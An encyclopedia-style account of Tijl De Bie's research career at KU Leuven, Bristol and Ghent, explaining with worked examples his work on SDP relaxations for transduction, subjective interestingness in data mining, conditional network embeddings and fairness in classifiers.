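# Tijl De Bie: academic career at KU Leuven, Bristol and Ghent

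## Training at KU Leuven and early work in machine learning, to 2006

Tijl De Bie is a Belgian computer scientist and a professor at Ghent University, where he heads the Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) group. He received his doctorate from KU Leuven in 2005 and did further research in Leuven and at the University of Southampton. He joined the University of Bristol in 2007 and later moved to Ghent.

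De Bie works in machine learning, the study of computer programs that find regularities in data and use them to make predictions. His most recent work deals with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers train these machine-learning models on large amounts of text to generate language. The European Research Council (ERC), a funding body of the European Union, has awarded him a Consolidator Grant, which goes to mid-career researchers, and an Advanced Grant, which goes to established ones. Each grant pays for one researcher's project.

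### Doctorate and first posts

De Bie wrote his thesis in Leuven's electrical engineering department, supervised by Bart De Moor. The Fund for Scientific Research – Flanders (FWO) paid for the doctorate and for visits abroad. In the slides from his thesis defence, *Semi-supervised learning based on kernel methods and graph cut algorithms*, De Bie thanked many colleagues, including Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Nello Cristianini, who had worked at the University of California, Davis. Cristianini, co-author of a textbook on support vector machines, became his closest early collaborator outside Leuven. They worked together on semi-supervised learning, yeast proteins and the evolution of gene families.

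By July 2006 De Bie had addresses in both Southampton's electronics and computer science department and Leuven's OKP research group. Cristianini had already moved to Bristol, and De Bie joined him there in 2007.

### Learning from a few labels

The thesis concerns the common situation where data are plentiful but labels are scarce. A biologist may have measurements on thousands of genes but need laboratory work to find out what each one does. A web user will mark only a handful of pages as interesting. Supervised learning trains a program to classify using only labelled examples. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and only sorts the data into coherent groups. Semi-supervised learning combines the few labelled examples with the many unlabelled ones. Researchers call the task transduction when those unlabelled examples are the only ones that need labels.

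De Bie offered three ways to do this. The first takes pairs of points that the user knows belong together or apart and finds a projection of the data that respects those pairs. An ordinary clustering program can then group the projected points. The second treats the data as a graph, with strong links between similar points, and splits it in two by cutting weak links while keeping the split consistent with the known labels. The third extends the support vector machine (SVM), the leading classifier at the time.

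An SVM draws the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest empty margin on either side. It is also a kernel method, which means the only description of the examples it needs is the kernel matrix, a table of similarities between pairs of them. The examples can therefore be texts, proteins or images, if someone can define a sensible similarity.

### From 2ⁿ labellings to a convex problem

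Vladimir Vapnik had proposed that transduction with SVMs should choose, from all the ways to label the unlabelled points, the one that allows the widest margin across labelled and unlabelled points together. Boundaries then tend to run between clusters rather than through them. Applying this criterion directly means trying every labelling. With two classes, n unlabelled points can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, which is 1,048,576 for n = 20 and more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. Exact search was practical only for fewer than a hundred unlabelled points. The usual program, Thorsten Joachims's SVMlight, started with a plausible labelling and swapped pairs of labels for as long as the result improved. This was fast, but the search could stop at a labelling that was far from the best because no single swap improved it.

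De Bie and Cristianini, in *Convex Methods for Transduction*, a paper for the 2003 NIPS machine-learning conference, searched over a matrix instead. Put the labels, each +1 or −1, in a column y and form the label matrix Γ = yyᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of labels i and j, so it equals +1 when the two points share a class and −1 when they differ. For three points with labels (+1, +1, −1), the matrix is:

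| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Point 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Point 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every label matrix has ones on its diagonal and has rank one, which here means that each row equals the first row or its negative. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. Conversely, any symmetric matrix of rank one with ones on its diagonal comes from some labelling, so these conditions restate the original problem exactly. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so De Bie and Cristianini dropped it and kept the others.

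Suppose that point 1 has the known label +1 and that points 2 and 3 have none. Let a, b and c be the matrix entries for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Four labellings are possible, and the one in the table has a = 1, b = −1, c = −1. After the relaxation, a, b and c may take any values between −1 and 1 that satisfy

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0.

This still excludes contradictions. If a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1, point 1 agrees with points 2 and 3 while they disagree with each other, and the left-hand side is −4. But the relaxation allows values between those of actual labellings. For example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 puts points 1 and 2 together and leaves point 3 unassigned. These values are the average of those for the labellings (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1), and the matrix has rank two.

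Admitting such compromises makes the set of permitted matrices convex: a mixture of two permitted matrices is itself permitted. The task becomes

minimise over Γ the maximum over α of 2αᵀ1 − αᵀ(K ⊙ Γ)α, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

K is the kernel matrix, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, 1 is a column of ones, α is a vector with one weight for each point, and C is a constant that the user sets. For a fixed labelling, the inner maximum equals one over the squared margin, plus a penalty for points that violate the margin. A small value therefore means a wide margin. The expression is linear in Γ, so the problem is convex and a search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. It is a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and standard software solves it in polynomial time.

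After this relaxation, the answer may no longer be a labelling. De Bie and Cristianini therefore took the column of Γ that belongs to a positively labelled point and rounded it, so that (1, 0.9, −0.7), say, becomes (+1, +1, −1). The relaxed set also contains matrices that are not even averages of labellings, such as the one with a = b = c = −½. Among three points in two classes, at least two must share a class, so a + b + c is at least −1 for any labelling or average of labellings, but in this matrix the sum is −1.5. In their chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), De Bie and Cristianini explained that they would ideally have allowed only the averages, but that nobody knew an efficient description of that set.

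In return, the method gives a bound on how far its answer is from the optimum. The relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum, and the value for the rounded labels is never below it. On the chapter's artificial problem with only two labelled points, the relaxed minimum was 35.318608 and the value for the rounded labels was 35.318613, so no other labelling could be much better. SVMlight got stuck at a solution with a narrower margin on the same problem. The size of the gap on a new problem is unknown until someone solves it, and De Bie and Cristianini left open whether the relaxation always comes within a fixed factor of the best margin.

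### Results and running time

The obstacle was computing time, which in the worst case grows with roughly the 6.5th power of the number of unlabelled points, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about 90. De Bie and Cristianini put the practical limit at around 1,000 labelled and 100 unlabelled points. This was a drawback because transduction helps most when unlabelled points far outnumber labelled ones.

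Their remedy, which they later called the subspace trick, first solves an eigenvalue problem that needs much less computation to find a few directions that capture the cluster structure of the data, then considers only label matrices built from those directions. This lowers the exponent to 4.5 and makes problems with more than 1,000 points feasible. However, it loses the check on the answer, because the true labelling may lie outside the chosen directions.

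In the NIPS paper, De Bie and Cristianini tested this faster version on 400 images of handwritten digits, only 20 of them labelled, with zeros and ones in one class and twos and threes in the other. They measured the ROC score, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of the positive class above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. An ordinary SVM, which ignored the unlabelled images, averaged 0.75. The new method averaged 0.959, and 0.993 when the total rose to 1,000 images with the same 20 labels. The experiment is good evidence that the unlabelled images helped, but it gives little evidence about how the method compares with rival transductive methods, because the paper compared it only with the ordinary SVM.

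The later chapter did make that comparison, on 780 texts, the articles of the Swiss constitution in English, French, German and Italian. The subspace method beat SVMlight at the easy task of sorting the texts by language but lost to it at the harder task of sorting them by topic. De Bie and Cristianini attributed the loss to having allowed only four directions, too few to capture the finer grouping by topic. In the same volume, edited by Chapelle and colleagues, Joachims judged the plain SDP too slow beyond 100 test examples and put the limit of the faster version at several thousand, while his own program handled up to 100,000.

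*Fast SDP Relaxations of Graph Cut Clustering, Transduction, and Other Combinatorial Problems* (De Bie and Cristianini, 2006) applied the idea to graph cuts and tested it on the same constitution. An earlier SDP for that problem, by Eric Xing and Jordan, had become impractical beyond about 150 points. The new formulation needed far fewer variables, and De Bie had put its limit at 1,000 points, or 5,000 with the subspace trick. With a small number of labels, it sorted the texts by language with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but the older eigenvalue method did equally well and needed less computation. The SDP made better use of labels only on the harder task of sorting by topic. Without any labels, the lowest cut value was considerably below that of the cut that matched either the languages or the topics. The program was then minimising the wrong quantity, which a few labels could correct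 but a better solver could not.

In *Deploying SDP for machine learning*, an overview he presented in Bruges in April 2007, De Bie expressed the common view of the time that SVMs were as flexible as neural networks but better, because their training problem was convex and they often generalised better to new data. Neural networks have since overtaken SVMs on most large tasks with text and images. From about 2012, bigger datasets and graphics processors made neural networks train well in practice, even though their training problem is not convex. Scarce labels are still a problem, but developers now usually train a large network, such as an LLM, on unlabelled data first and then adjust it with a smaller labelled set.

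### Yeast proteins and gene families

De Bie's early work also used SDP on a problem that needed no relaxation. In *A statistical framework for genomic data fusion*, Lanckriet, De Bie and colleagues (2004) wanted to recognise two classes of protein in yeast: ribosomal proteins, which belong to the cell's protein-making machinery, and membrane proteins, which sit in the cell's membranes. The evidence came in incompatible formats. Protein sequences are strings of letters, each gene's activity is a list of numbers from 441 experiments, and known interactions between proteins form a network.

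Kernels made them comparable. The team computed seven kernel matrices, four from the sequences, two from the interactions and one from gene activity. One of the sequence kernels compared the rhythm with which water-repelling stretches recur along a protein, a useful clue because a membrane protein typically crosses its membrane several times. Once each source had become a table of similarities between the same proteins, the tables could be added together as

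K = μ₁K₁ + μ₂K₂ + … + μ₇K₇,

with no weight μ below zero. An SDP chose the weights and trained the SVM in one step, favouring the combination that separated the labelled proteins best. The weights also indicated how much each source contributed.

For both classes of protein, the classifier that used all the data performed significantly better than the same classifier on any single type of data. It also beat an unweighted sum of the kernels, which shows that choosing the weights improved on just pooling the data. When Lanckriet and colleagues added artificial noise, the classifier still performed well.

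In *CAFE* (2006), De Bie, Cristianini and colleagues moved from classifying genes to studying how gene families change in size. A gene family is a group of related genes that grows or shrinks over evolutionary time as species gain or lose copies. Biologists generally attributed large changes in family size to natural selection, without testing whether chance could account for them. CAFE, short for Computational Analysis of gene Family Evolution, is a program for testing this. Co-author Matthew Hahn of Indiana University and others had introduced the underlying model the year before.

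The model is a random process of birth and death in which every gene has the same probability, λ, of duplicating as of disappearing in each unit of time. The user supplies an evolutionary tree, with branch lengths in units of time, and the size of each family in the living species. The user can set λ by hand, or the program can try a range of values and keep the one that makes the data most likely. CAFE then infers the most probable size of each family in each ancestral species and computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed sizes would be if the model were true. For a surprising family, it looks for the branch of the tree where the unusual change took place, for example by removing a branch from the calculation and checking whether the p-value rises considerably.

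The paper's results concern computing more than biology. Estimating λ for 10,000 families in five species took ten hours on a desktop Macintosh. A closer test of 150 of those families, all with p-values below 0.0001, took another five and a half hours. Chance alone would put about one family in 10,000 below that level, so the simple model clearly failed for some of them. Natural selection is one possible reason. De Bie and colleagues suggested another, the duplication or loss of a stretch of chromosome carrying several related genes. The assumption of a single rate for every family could also be wrong. Hahn's laboratory has kept developing the program, and the fifth version, from 2020, lets the rate differ between families.

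## The University of Bristol and the first ERC grant, from 2007

De Bie became Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bristol in January 2007. By the end of 2011 he was a Senior Lecturer, and he later became a Reader, the equivalent of an associate professor, in the Department of Engineering Mathematics. He and Cristianini both belonged to the university's Intelligent Systems Laboratory, where De Bie developed a mathematical measure of how interesting a finding in a dataset is to a particular person. This measure was the subject of his first ERC grant.

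### The Bristol group

On his personal web page from the Bristol years, De Bie described his field as data science, with applications in music, bioinformatics, text mining and media analysis. He listed former group members including Akis Kontonasios and Eirini Spyropoulou, his co-authors on the theory of interestingness, and Matt McVicar, Raúl Santos-Rodríguez and Yizhao Ni, his co-authors on music. He was recruiting for the ERC project and for another on detecting new musical styles, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public body. Jefrey Lijffijt was about to join the group.

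By March 2015 McVicar was back as a research associate and Santos-Rodríguez was a lecturer, according to the staff list De Bie posted on the Data Science Lab @ Bristol website. De Bie, Cristianini and their Bristol colleague Peter Flach chaired the programme committee of the 2012 ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining.

### Predicting hit songs

The group's best-known music study tested whether a program could recognise a hit from its sound. The University of Bristol's *Can science predict a hit song?*, a December 2011 press release, describes the work by Ni, Santos-Rodríguez, McVicar and De Bie. They took 50 years of the UK top 40 singles chart and tried to separate songs that peaked in the top five from songs that never rose above position 30. The program computed 23 features of each song, such as tempo, loudness and the simplicity of its chords, gave each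 feature a weight and added up the weighted values. The weights changed over time because tastes changed. Danceability, for instance, hardly mattered before the 1980s but helped a song afterwards.

The program put 60 per cent of songs in the right group. This is a modest result, since guessing would be right half the time if the groups were equal in size. The team had also made the task easier by leaving out songs that peaked between the two groups. Accuracy was lowest around 1980, which the press release attributed to an unusually creative period in pop. Alternatively, the 23 features may have missed whatever made a hit in those years. In January 2012, the team released a web app for scoring songs, and De Bie warned that a high score would not guarantee a hit, according to the University of Bristol's *Web app could find out if a song has the X Factor* (2012).

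### Too many patterns

De Bie's main theoretical work at Bristol was in exploratory data mining, which means searching data for interesting patterns without choosing a question in advance. For example, a shop might have a table with a row for each customer, a column for each product and a 1 wherever a customer has bought a product. A simple pattern in this table is a frequent itemset, a set of products that many customers buy together.

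Programs find such sets easily, but find far too many. In one of De Bie's experiments, the rows were 843 abstracts of research papers and the columns were words. The program found almost 2.8 million sets of words that occurred together in at least five abstracts, even though it counted a set only if adding any other word would have reduced the number of abstracts containing it. Gallo, De Bie and Cristianini had already argued in *MINI* (2007) that the usual ways of condensing these lists left them too long and full of near-repetitions. De Bie continued this work under an EPSRC grant, *From Frequent Itemsets to Informative Patterns*, which he led from October 2009 to September 2013.

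Researchers had proposed around a hundred formulas for ranking patterns of this kind. Most were objective, meaning they depended only on the data. But a pattern can be strong in the data and still be obvious to the user. If nearly everyone buys bread and nearly everyone buys milk, many people will buy both, as any shopkeeper knows. Avi Silberschatz and Alexander Tuzhilin therefore introduced subjective measures in 1995, which compare a pattern with what the user believes. They wrote the beliefs as separate rules, each with a degree of confidence, and tested patterns against one belief at a time.

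A later method shuffled the table at random many times, keeping the total of every row and column fixed, and checked how often a pattern turned up by chance. This is too slow to guide a search through millions of candidates, and it is imprecise for rare events because a thousand shuffled tables are too few to distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million. De Bie wanted a formula that would give the probability directly.

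### From beliefs to a background distribution

De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, represented the user's beliefs by a background distribution P, a probability distribution over all the datasets that the user considers possible. Nobody could write down such a distribution in full. Users can, however, state a few expectations, such as how many products each customer bought and how many customers bought each product. Each expectation becomes a constraint on P:

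Σₓ P(x) fᵢ(x) = dᵢ.

Here x is a possible dataset, fᵢ(x) is a property of it, such as the number of purchases by customer 1, and dᵢ is the value the user expects.

Many distributions usually meet the constraints, and De Bie chose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σₓ P(x) log P(x), which measures how uncertain a distribution leaves us about the data. Suppose a user believes only that a customer has an even chance of buying each of two products. If the purchases are independent, the four possible outcomes each have probability ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. A distribution in which the customer always buys both or neither also fits the belief, but its entropy is only 1 bit because it includes a link between the products that the user never mentioned. Any distribution with less than the maximum entropy similarly adds knowledge that the user did not supply.

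De Bie (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining*, gave a second argument, which does not require P to be a good guess at what the user thinks. An efficient code gives probable datasets short descriptions and improbable ones long descriptions, with a dataset of probability P(x) taking −log₂ P(x) bits. If we do not know the user's true beliefs, we can choose the code with the smallest average length in the worst case. For a single cell of the table and a user with no beliefs about it, setting the probability of a purchase to 0.5 means the cell takes 1 bit whether or not there was a purchase. With a probability of 0.9, it takes only 0.15 bits if there was a purchase, but 3.3 bits if there was not. In general, the safest choice is again the maximum-entropy distribution.

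Finding this distribution is a convex problem, like the semidefinite programs of De Bie's doctorate. The solution has the form

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the program adjusts one number λᵢ for each constraint. When the constraints are the row and column totals, every cell becomes independent of the others. The odds of a purchase are then a factor for the customer multiplied by a factor for the product. If both factors are ⅓, the odds are 1 to 9 and the probability is 0.1. If both are 3, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 0.9.

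De Bie fitted this model to ten databases, some with 100,000 rows, in less than six seconds each. When he needed several random tables, generating them from the model was about 30 times faster than shuffling.

### Scoring a pattern

The information content of a pattern is −log₂ P(pattern), the number of bits the user learns when told that the pattern is present, where P represents the user's expectations. For example, two customers who have both bought the same three products form a block of six purchases. If the user expected each purchase with probability 0.1, the block had probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and its information content is 19.9 bits. If the user expected each purchase with probability 0.9, the same block had probability 0.53 and carries only 0.9 bits.

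Information alone would be a poor guide, since the whole table carries the most information and no one can take it in. De Bie therefore divided information content by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the pattern. *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets* (2017), a later application of the framework, treats this length as the effort a user makes to understand the pattern and take it in. The score is

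interestingness = −log₂ P(pattern) / description length.

If naming each row or column takes one bit, the block of two customers and three products takes 5 bits, and its score is about 4.0 with the unlikely purchases and 0.18 with the likely ones. De Bie's own code for blocks also gets longer as more rows and columns are named, but it adds a constant that depends on the size of the table.

| Block | Probability of each purchase | Information (bits) | Description (bits) | Score |
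|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 customers × 3 products | 0.1 | 19.9 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2 customers × 3 products | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 1 customer × 6 products | 0.1 | 19.9 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 3 customers × 3 products | 0.1 | 29.9 | 6 | 5.0 |

The single customer with six purchases scores lower because the same amount of information takes longer to describe. Larger square blocks score well because they gain cells faster than rows and columns.

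The ratio suits a user with limited time who wants to learn as much as possible from a short list. De Bie noted that a user who wanted to know the entire dataset should subtract the description length instead, since the difference is the number of bits the pattern saves overall. In the example, this gives a saving of 14.9 bits for the unlikely block and a loss of 4.1 bits for the likely one.

### Updating the distribution

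Once the user has seen a pattern, P must change. De Bie removed every dataset that does not contain the pattern and scaled up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1:

P′(x) = P(x) / P(pattern) if x contains the pattern, and 0 otherwise.

After the user has seen the unlikely block, every table that contains it becomes a million times more probable. Its six cells now have probability 1, and the other cells keep their old probabilities because the cells were independent. Showing the same block again would carry no information. If the block of three customers and three products contains the six known purchases, only three of its cells are new. They carry 10.0 bits, so the block's score falls from 5.0 to 1.7. The method therefore avoids near-repetitions without a separate rule.

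An update can also correct a mistaken belief. Suppose the table has ten customers and ten products, and the user expected ten purchases in all, which gives each cell a probability of 0.1. After the update, the user expects 15.4 purchases, with 6 in the six-cell block and 9.4 in the other 94 cells. The original constraint no longer holds. De Bie intended this because the user has learned that the first estimate was probably too low.

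The program builds a list by picking the pattern with the highest score, updating P and repeating. Finding the best set of patterns for a given total description length is computationally hard, but De Bie showed that, for blocks, the patterns at the top of the list always carry at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the information that any set of the same total length could carry. This guarantee depends on picking patterns by information per bit of description, which is another reason to use that ratio.

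The same reasoning applies to other methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to plot data with many variables by projecting the points onto the directions in which they vary most. De Bie showed that these projections are the most informative for a user who knows the average of the data and expects an equal spread in every direction. A user who already knows that the data are stretched in one direction would learn more from a different projection.

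### Tests on paper abstracts

De Bie tested the measure on three collections of research abstracts, two from data-mining conferences and one from the medical database PubMed. He assumed the user knew how common each word was and how long each abstract was. In his own judgement, the top-ranked blocks often matched major topics in the field, whereas an older method that ranked blocks by area favoured small groups of common words. All of the top 50 blocks in each collection scored higher than the best block in a randomised version of the same table, so they were unlikely to be due to chance. Only a few scored above 1, so most took more bits to describe than they conveyed.

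He also planted artificial blocks in the tables, adjusting the surrounding cells so that words and abstracts kept their usual frequencies. His measure ranked the planted blocks much higher than the older method did. This is stronger evidence than his reading of the topics, since he knew in advance which blocks the program should find. But neither test shows whether other users would have found the results interesting, as he did not ask any.

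### FORSIED

In *A Theoretical Framework for Exploratory Data Mining*, a short survey from 2013, De Bie and Spyropoulou hoped that the theory would lead to a toolbox for experts and lay users. They still needed to combine methods that handled different kinds of data and beliefs. A Consolidator Grant from the ERC's 2013 call funded De Bie to continue the work. His project, *Formalizing Subjective Interestingness in Exploratory Data Mining* (FORSIED), ran from 1 May 2014 to 30 April 2019.

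The project aimed to model the user's beliefs "as much as the data itself", according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Until then, researchers had typically imagined a purpose, invented a measure for it and written an algorithm to match, so only experts could tell which algorithm they needed. De Bie proposed a single framework that would model users' expectations automatically and make data mining accessible to non-experts.

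The grant was €1,549,315. CORDIS lists €1,294,675 of this, about 84 per cent, for Ghent University, where De Bie moved during the project, and €254,640 for Bristol.

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project produced the framework and used it to build methods for relational databases, networks and visualising complex data. The new methods handled some problems that had been impractical before and did better than existing methods on others, but the summary has no figures to support these comparisons. It lists journalism studies, the job market and the justice system as possible future areas of use. The methods it describes are for particular tasks, rather than the general toolbox that De Bie and Spyropoulou had hoped for.

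The framework also applies to networks. A close-knit group is more surprising, and so more informative, when the user believes its members have few friends than when the user believes they have many. *Explainable Subgraphs with Surprising Densities* (2020) used the same ratio to search for surprisingly close-knit groups.

The final report describes new ways to define privacy and fairness as an important side result. For privacy, a measure of how much a person learns from a pattern can also measure how much publishing that pattern reveals. For fairness, a background distribution can include a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, as already known. A method that looks only for new information is then less likely to reproduce it.

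Other data-mining research has taken up De Bie's approach. *A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019) adapted his formula for analysts who explore company data. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) used a background model, information content and description length to explain the decisions of graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items.

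### Finding out what users believe

The main practical objection is that people find it hard to say what they believe about a dataset. If the background distribution leaves out something the user knows, the program will present it as a discovery. In the shop example, the manager may know that two customers always buy the same three products, but if the manager has not entered this, the block still scores 4.0.

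De Bie accepted in 2011 that the framework would lose most of its appeal if users could not specify their beliefs. He replied that general statements, such as an average or a variance, are often enough. He also argued that omissions are corrected as the program runs, because it shows the user the familiar patterns first and then stops counting them as new. This works for a handful of missing beliefs, but an expert with years of experience might have to read through a long list of familiar patterns, which is the effort the method was meant to save.

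*Interactive Visual Data Exploration with Subjective Feedback* (2017), by Puolamäki, Oikarinen, De Bie and colleagues, presents SIDER, a program that lets users record what they have learned by marking it on a picture of the data. SIDER starts with a simple bell-shaped background distribution and draws the data from the angle at which the data and the distribution differ most. The user marks any clusters, and the program updates the distribution and looks for the next most informative angle. In one artificial example, 150 points in three dimensions formed four clusters, but two of them overlapped in the first view and looked like one. After the user marked the three visible clusters, the next view separated the two that had overlapped.

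SIDER's users mark clusters, which is much easier than writing constraints and requires no mathematics. But they can mark only what they see on the screen, so the program has no record of their prior beliefs unless they enter them. Puolamäki and colleagues measured the program's speed and worked through examples with real data, but these results do not show how accurately the marks represent a user's beliefs.

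Large language models offer another source of expectations. *DiSARM* (Liu and Kashima, 2026) first used conventional statistics to find reliable rules about products that people buy together. GPT-5.1 then scored each rule from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to predict from ordinary knowledge of shoppers. On more than three million grocery orders, a second language model gave the selected rules an average surprise score of 2.00, compared with 1.00 for rules chosen by three classical measures, although the classical rules were statistically stronger.

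DiSARM does not use De Bie's formula or require users to state their beliefs. It estimates what would surprise people in general, while De Bie's measure concerns one person. A shop manager who already knows about an odd pair of products could still find it near the top of the list, with no way to mark it as known.

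## The move to Ghent University and the AIDA research group

In March 2015 De Bie still listed himself as a Reader at Bristol. By January 2017 he was leading a five-year project at Ghent University, so he probably moved between those dates, while FORSIED was running. He is now a professor in Ghent's Department of Electronics and Information Systems and head of the AIDA Research Group, which introduces him without mentioning a named chair. He is also a member of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. ELLIS's *Tijl De Bie* lists his areas as interpretability, fairness and safety.

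The FWO, which had funded De Bie's doctorate, also funded the project that began in 2017. researchportal.be's *Exploring Data* lists Rik Van de Walle as co-promoter and gives the subject as the theory of data exploration, with applications to web, multimedia and biological data. The grant may have come from Odysseus, an FWO programme that brings researchers with careers abroad to Flanders. According to the FWO, the programme combines a university position with five years of funding to build a team. De Bie's background and the length of his project both fit, but this is unconfirmed, and researchportal.be lists the grant under general research projects.

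### AIDA and its funding

AIDA belongs to IDLab, the Internet Technology and Data Science Lab, in which Ghent works with the University of Antwerp. At Ghent, De Bie has published on networks, fairness, job recommendation, the analysis of financial statements and a search tool for Belgian national politics. *Tijl De Bie*, an entry in a database of computer-science papers, lists at least 167 papers by him from 2003 to 2024.

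Several Flemish funders have supported this work alongside the ERC. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) acknowledges the FWO, the Flemish government's AI research programme and Ghent's Special Research Fund (BOF), which paid for Maarten Buyl's doctoral scholarship.

Buyl and Jefrey Lijffijt have been two of De Bie's main collaborators at Ghent. De Bie recruited Lijffijt at Bristol, and by 2018 both were at IDLab in Ghent. *Jefrey Lijffijt*, from the same database, still lists Ghent as his affiliation and at least 72 papers up to 2024. Lijffijt also co-edited proceedings of the 2020 ECML PKDD, the conference whose programme committee De Bie had co-chaired in 2012.

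### Keeping known structure out of an embedding

Lijffijt and De Bie worked with Bo Kang to apply the idea of a background distribution to network embeddings, which give every node in a network a position in space so that linked nodes tend to lie close together. Programs can then use the distances between nodes to predict missing links or draw a map of the network.

Some networks are hard to represent as points in space. A node with very many links has to sit near the centre to be close to all its neighbours, so its position mostly reflects how many links it has. *Conditional Network Embeddings* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2018) proposed encoding such information in a prior distribution, so that the positions can represent the remaining structure. The method, CNE, uses a maximum-entropy prior, as FORSIED did, based on expected totals such as the number of links per node. This gives each pair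 of nodes its own prior probability of a link.

Kang and colleagues then assumed that distances between linked nodes follow half a bell curve with spread 1, and distances between unlinked nodes a wider one with spread 2. By Bayes' rule, for two nodes at distance d,

odds of a link = prior odds × 2 exp(−0.375 d²).

Two nodes in the same place have twice their prior odds of a link. The odds equal the prior odds at a distance of about 1.36 and fall to about a fifteenth of that level at a distance of 3.

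The program moves the nodes to make the actual network as probable as possible. It pulls linked nodes together, more strongly if the model gives their link a low probability, and pushes unlinked nodes apart, more strongly if the model gives a link between them a high probability.

Suppose that, in a company, half of all pairs of colleagues in the same department work together, but only 10 per cent of pairs in different departments do. The overall figure is 20 per cent. At the neutral distance of 1.36, the average pull is the share of linked pairs times (1 − prior), and the average push is the share of unlinked pairs times the prior:

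| Prior knowledge | Pairs | Prior | Average pull | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure only | Same department | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Overall figure only | Different departments | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Departments | Same department | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Departments | Different departments | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the prior contains only the overall figure, colleagues from the same department end up close together and the map shows the departments. When the prior includes the departments, the forces cancel on average, and those that remain come from contacts the departments do not explain, such as those within a project team drawn from several departments.

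To test CNE, Kang and colleagues hid half the links in six networks and measured how well each method could tell the hidden links from unlinked pairs. With the number of links per node as prior knowledge, CNE had a higher ROC score than all eight other methods on every network. On a network of words from Wikipedia, it scored only slightly higher than a simple rule that multiplies the two nodes' numbers of links (0.916 against 0.913). On a university database of students, courses and teachers, adding knowledge of which kinds of item tend to be linked raised CNE's score from 0.944 to 0.983.

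Anyone who reuses a CNE embedding has to keep the prior with it, because the positions are less useful alone. When Kang and colleagues gave only the positions to a standard classifier, CNE was worse than the best competing methods at predicting labels such as bloggers' interests. It did much better when they added each interest to the network as a node and predicted links to it, because CNE uses the prior to predict links.

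### Jobs and fairness

De Bie obtained a further ERC grant, a Proof of Concept, to apply FORSIED's results to the job market. According to CORDIS, the proposal described a growing skills gap as machines take over tasks, and named CNE as a method for matching people to work. Job recommendation can be treated as link prediction, with people and vacancies as the nodes.

Buyl's doctoral research had a similar aim. He joined the Ghent department in September 2019, and researchportal.be's *Maarten Buyl* lists a BOF doctoral grant from November 2020 to December 2023 for a network-embedding approach to a "fair, efficient and fulfilling job market". A program that learns from past hiring can repeat past discrimination. *DeBayes* (2020), his first paper with De Bie, dealt with this by putting the sensitive trait into CNE's prior, in line with FORSIED's approach to fairness. In 2022, he, Christina Cociancig,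 Cristina Frattone and Nele Roekens published a study that combined ethical, legal and technical analysis of disability discrimination in hiring.

### Moving scores to the nearest fair ones

*Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* extended this work from networks to classifiers that score people, such as applicants for a loan or a university place. Buyl and De Bie used two common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same error rates, both for qualified people who are rejected and for unqualified people who are accepted.

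A simple way to train a fairer classifier is to add a penalty for the gap between the groups' average scores. This ignores who received which score. Buyl and De Bie instead measured how much work it would take to turn the classifier's scores into fair ones. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount of score moved from person i to person j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between their features, leaving out protected traits, the penalty is

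OTF = minimum over P of Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

The moves must start from the classifier's scores and end at scores that meet the fairness definition. Their total stays the same.

Suppose two men score 0.9 and 0.5, and two women both score 0.5. The men average 0.7 and the women 0.5, so demographic parity requires a transfer of 0.2 from the men to the women. Suppose also that the first man and the first woman have similar qualifications, at a distance of 1, and that every other pairing of a man and a woman is at least 5 apart. The penalty is smallest when the 0.2 moves from the first man to the first woman. Both then score 0.7, each group averages 0.6, and the penalty is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the most similar man and woman were 5 apart, the penalty would be 1.0, but the simple penalty would stay the same.

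For a gap of a given size, the penalty is smallest when very similar people receive different scores, which many people would call the clearest unfairness. The measure favours solutions that exchange scores between similar people, but it is a poor indicator of how serious a gap is.

Training minimises

(1 − α) × prediction error + α × OTF,

where the user chooses α between 0 and 1 to set the importance of fairness. The exact penalty is a linear program, which gives no usable slope for adjusting the classifier. Buyl and De Bie therefore added an entropy term that spreads the transfers out. The smoothed cost may not be zero for a classifier that is already fair, so they subtracted a correction that makes it zero.

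They tested the method on four standard datasets covering American incomes, bank marketing, the Dutch census and diabetes patients. For demographic parity, it lost about as much accuracy as simpler penalties for the same gain in fairness. For equalised odds, it did clearly better on the income data and better on the diabetes data, but no method stood out on the Dutch census. The method can handle several sensitive traits at once, including continuous ones such as age, but it needs more computation.

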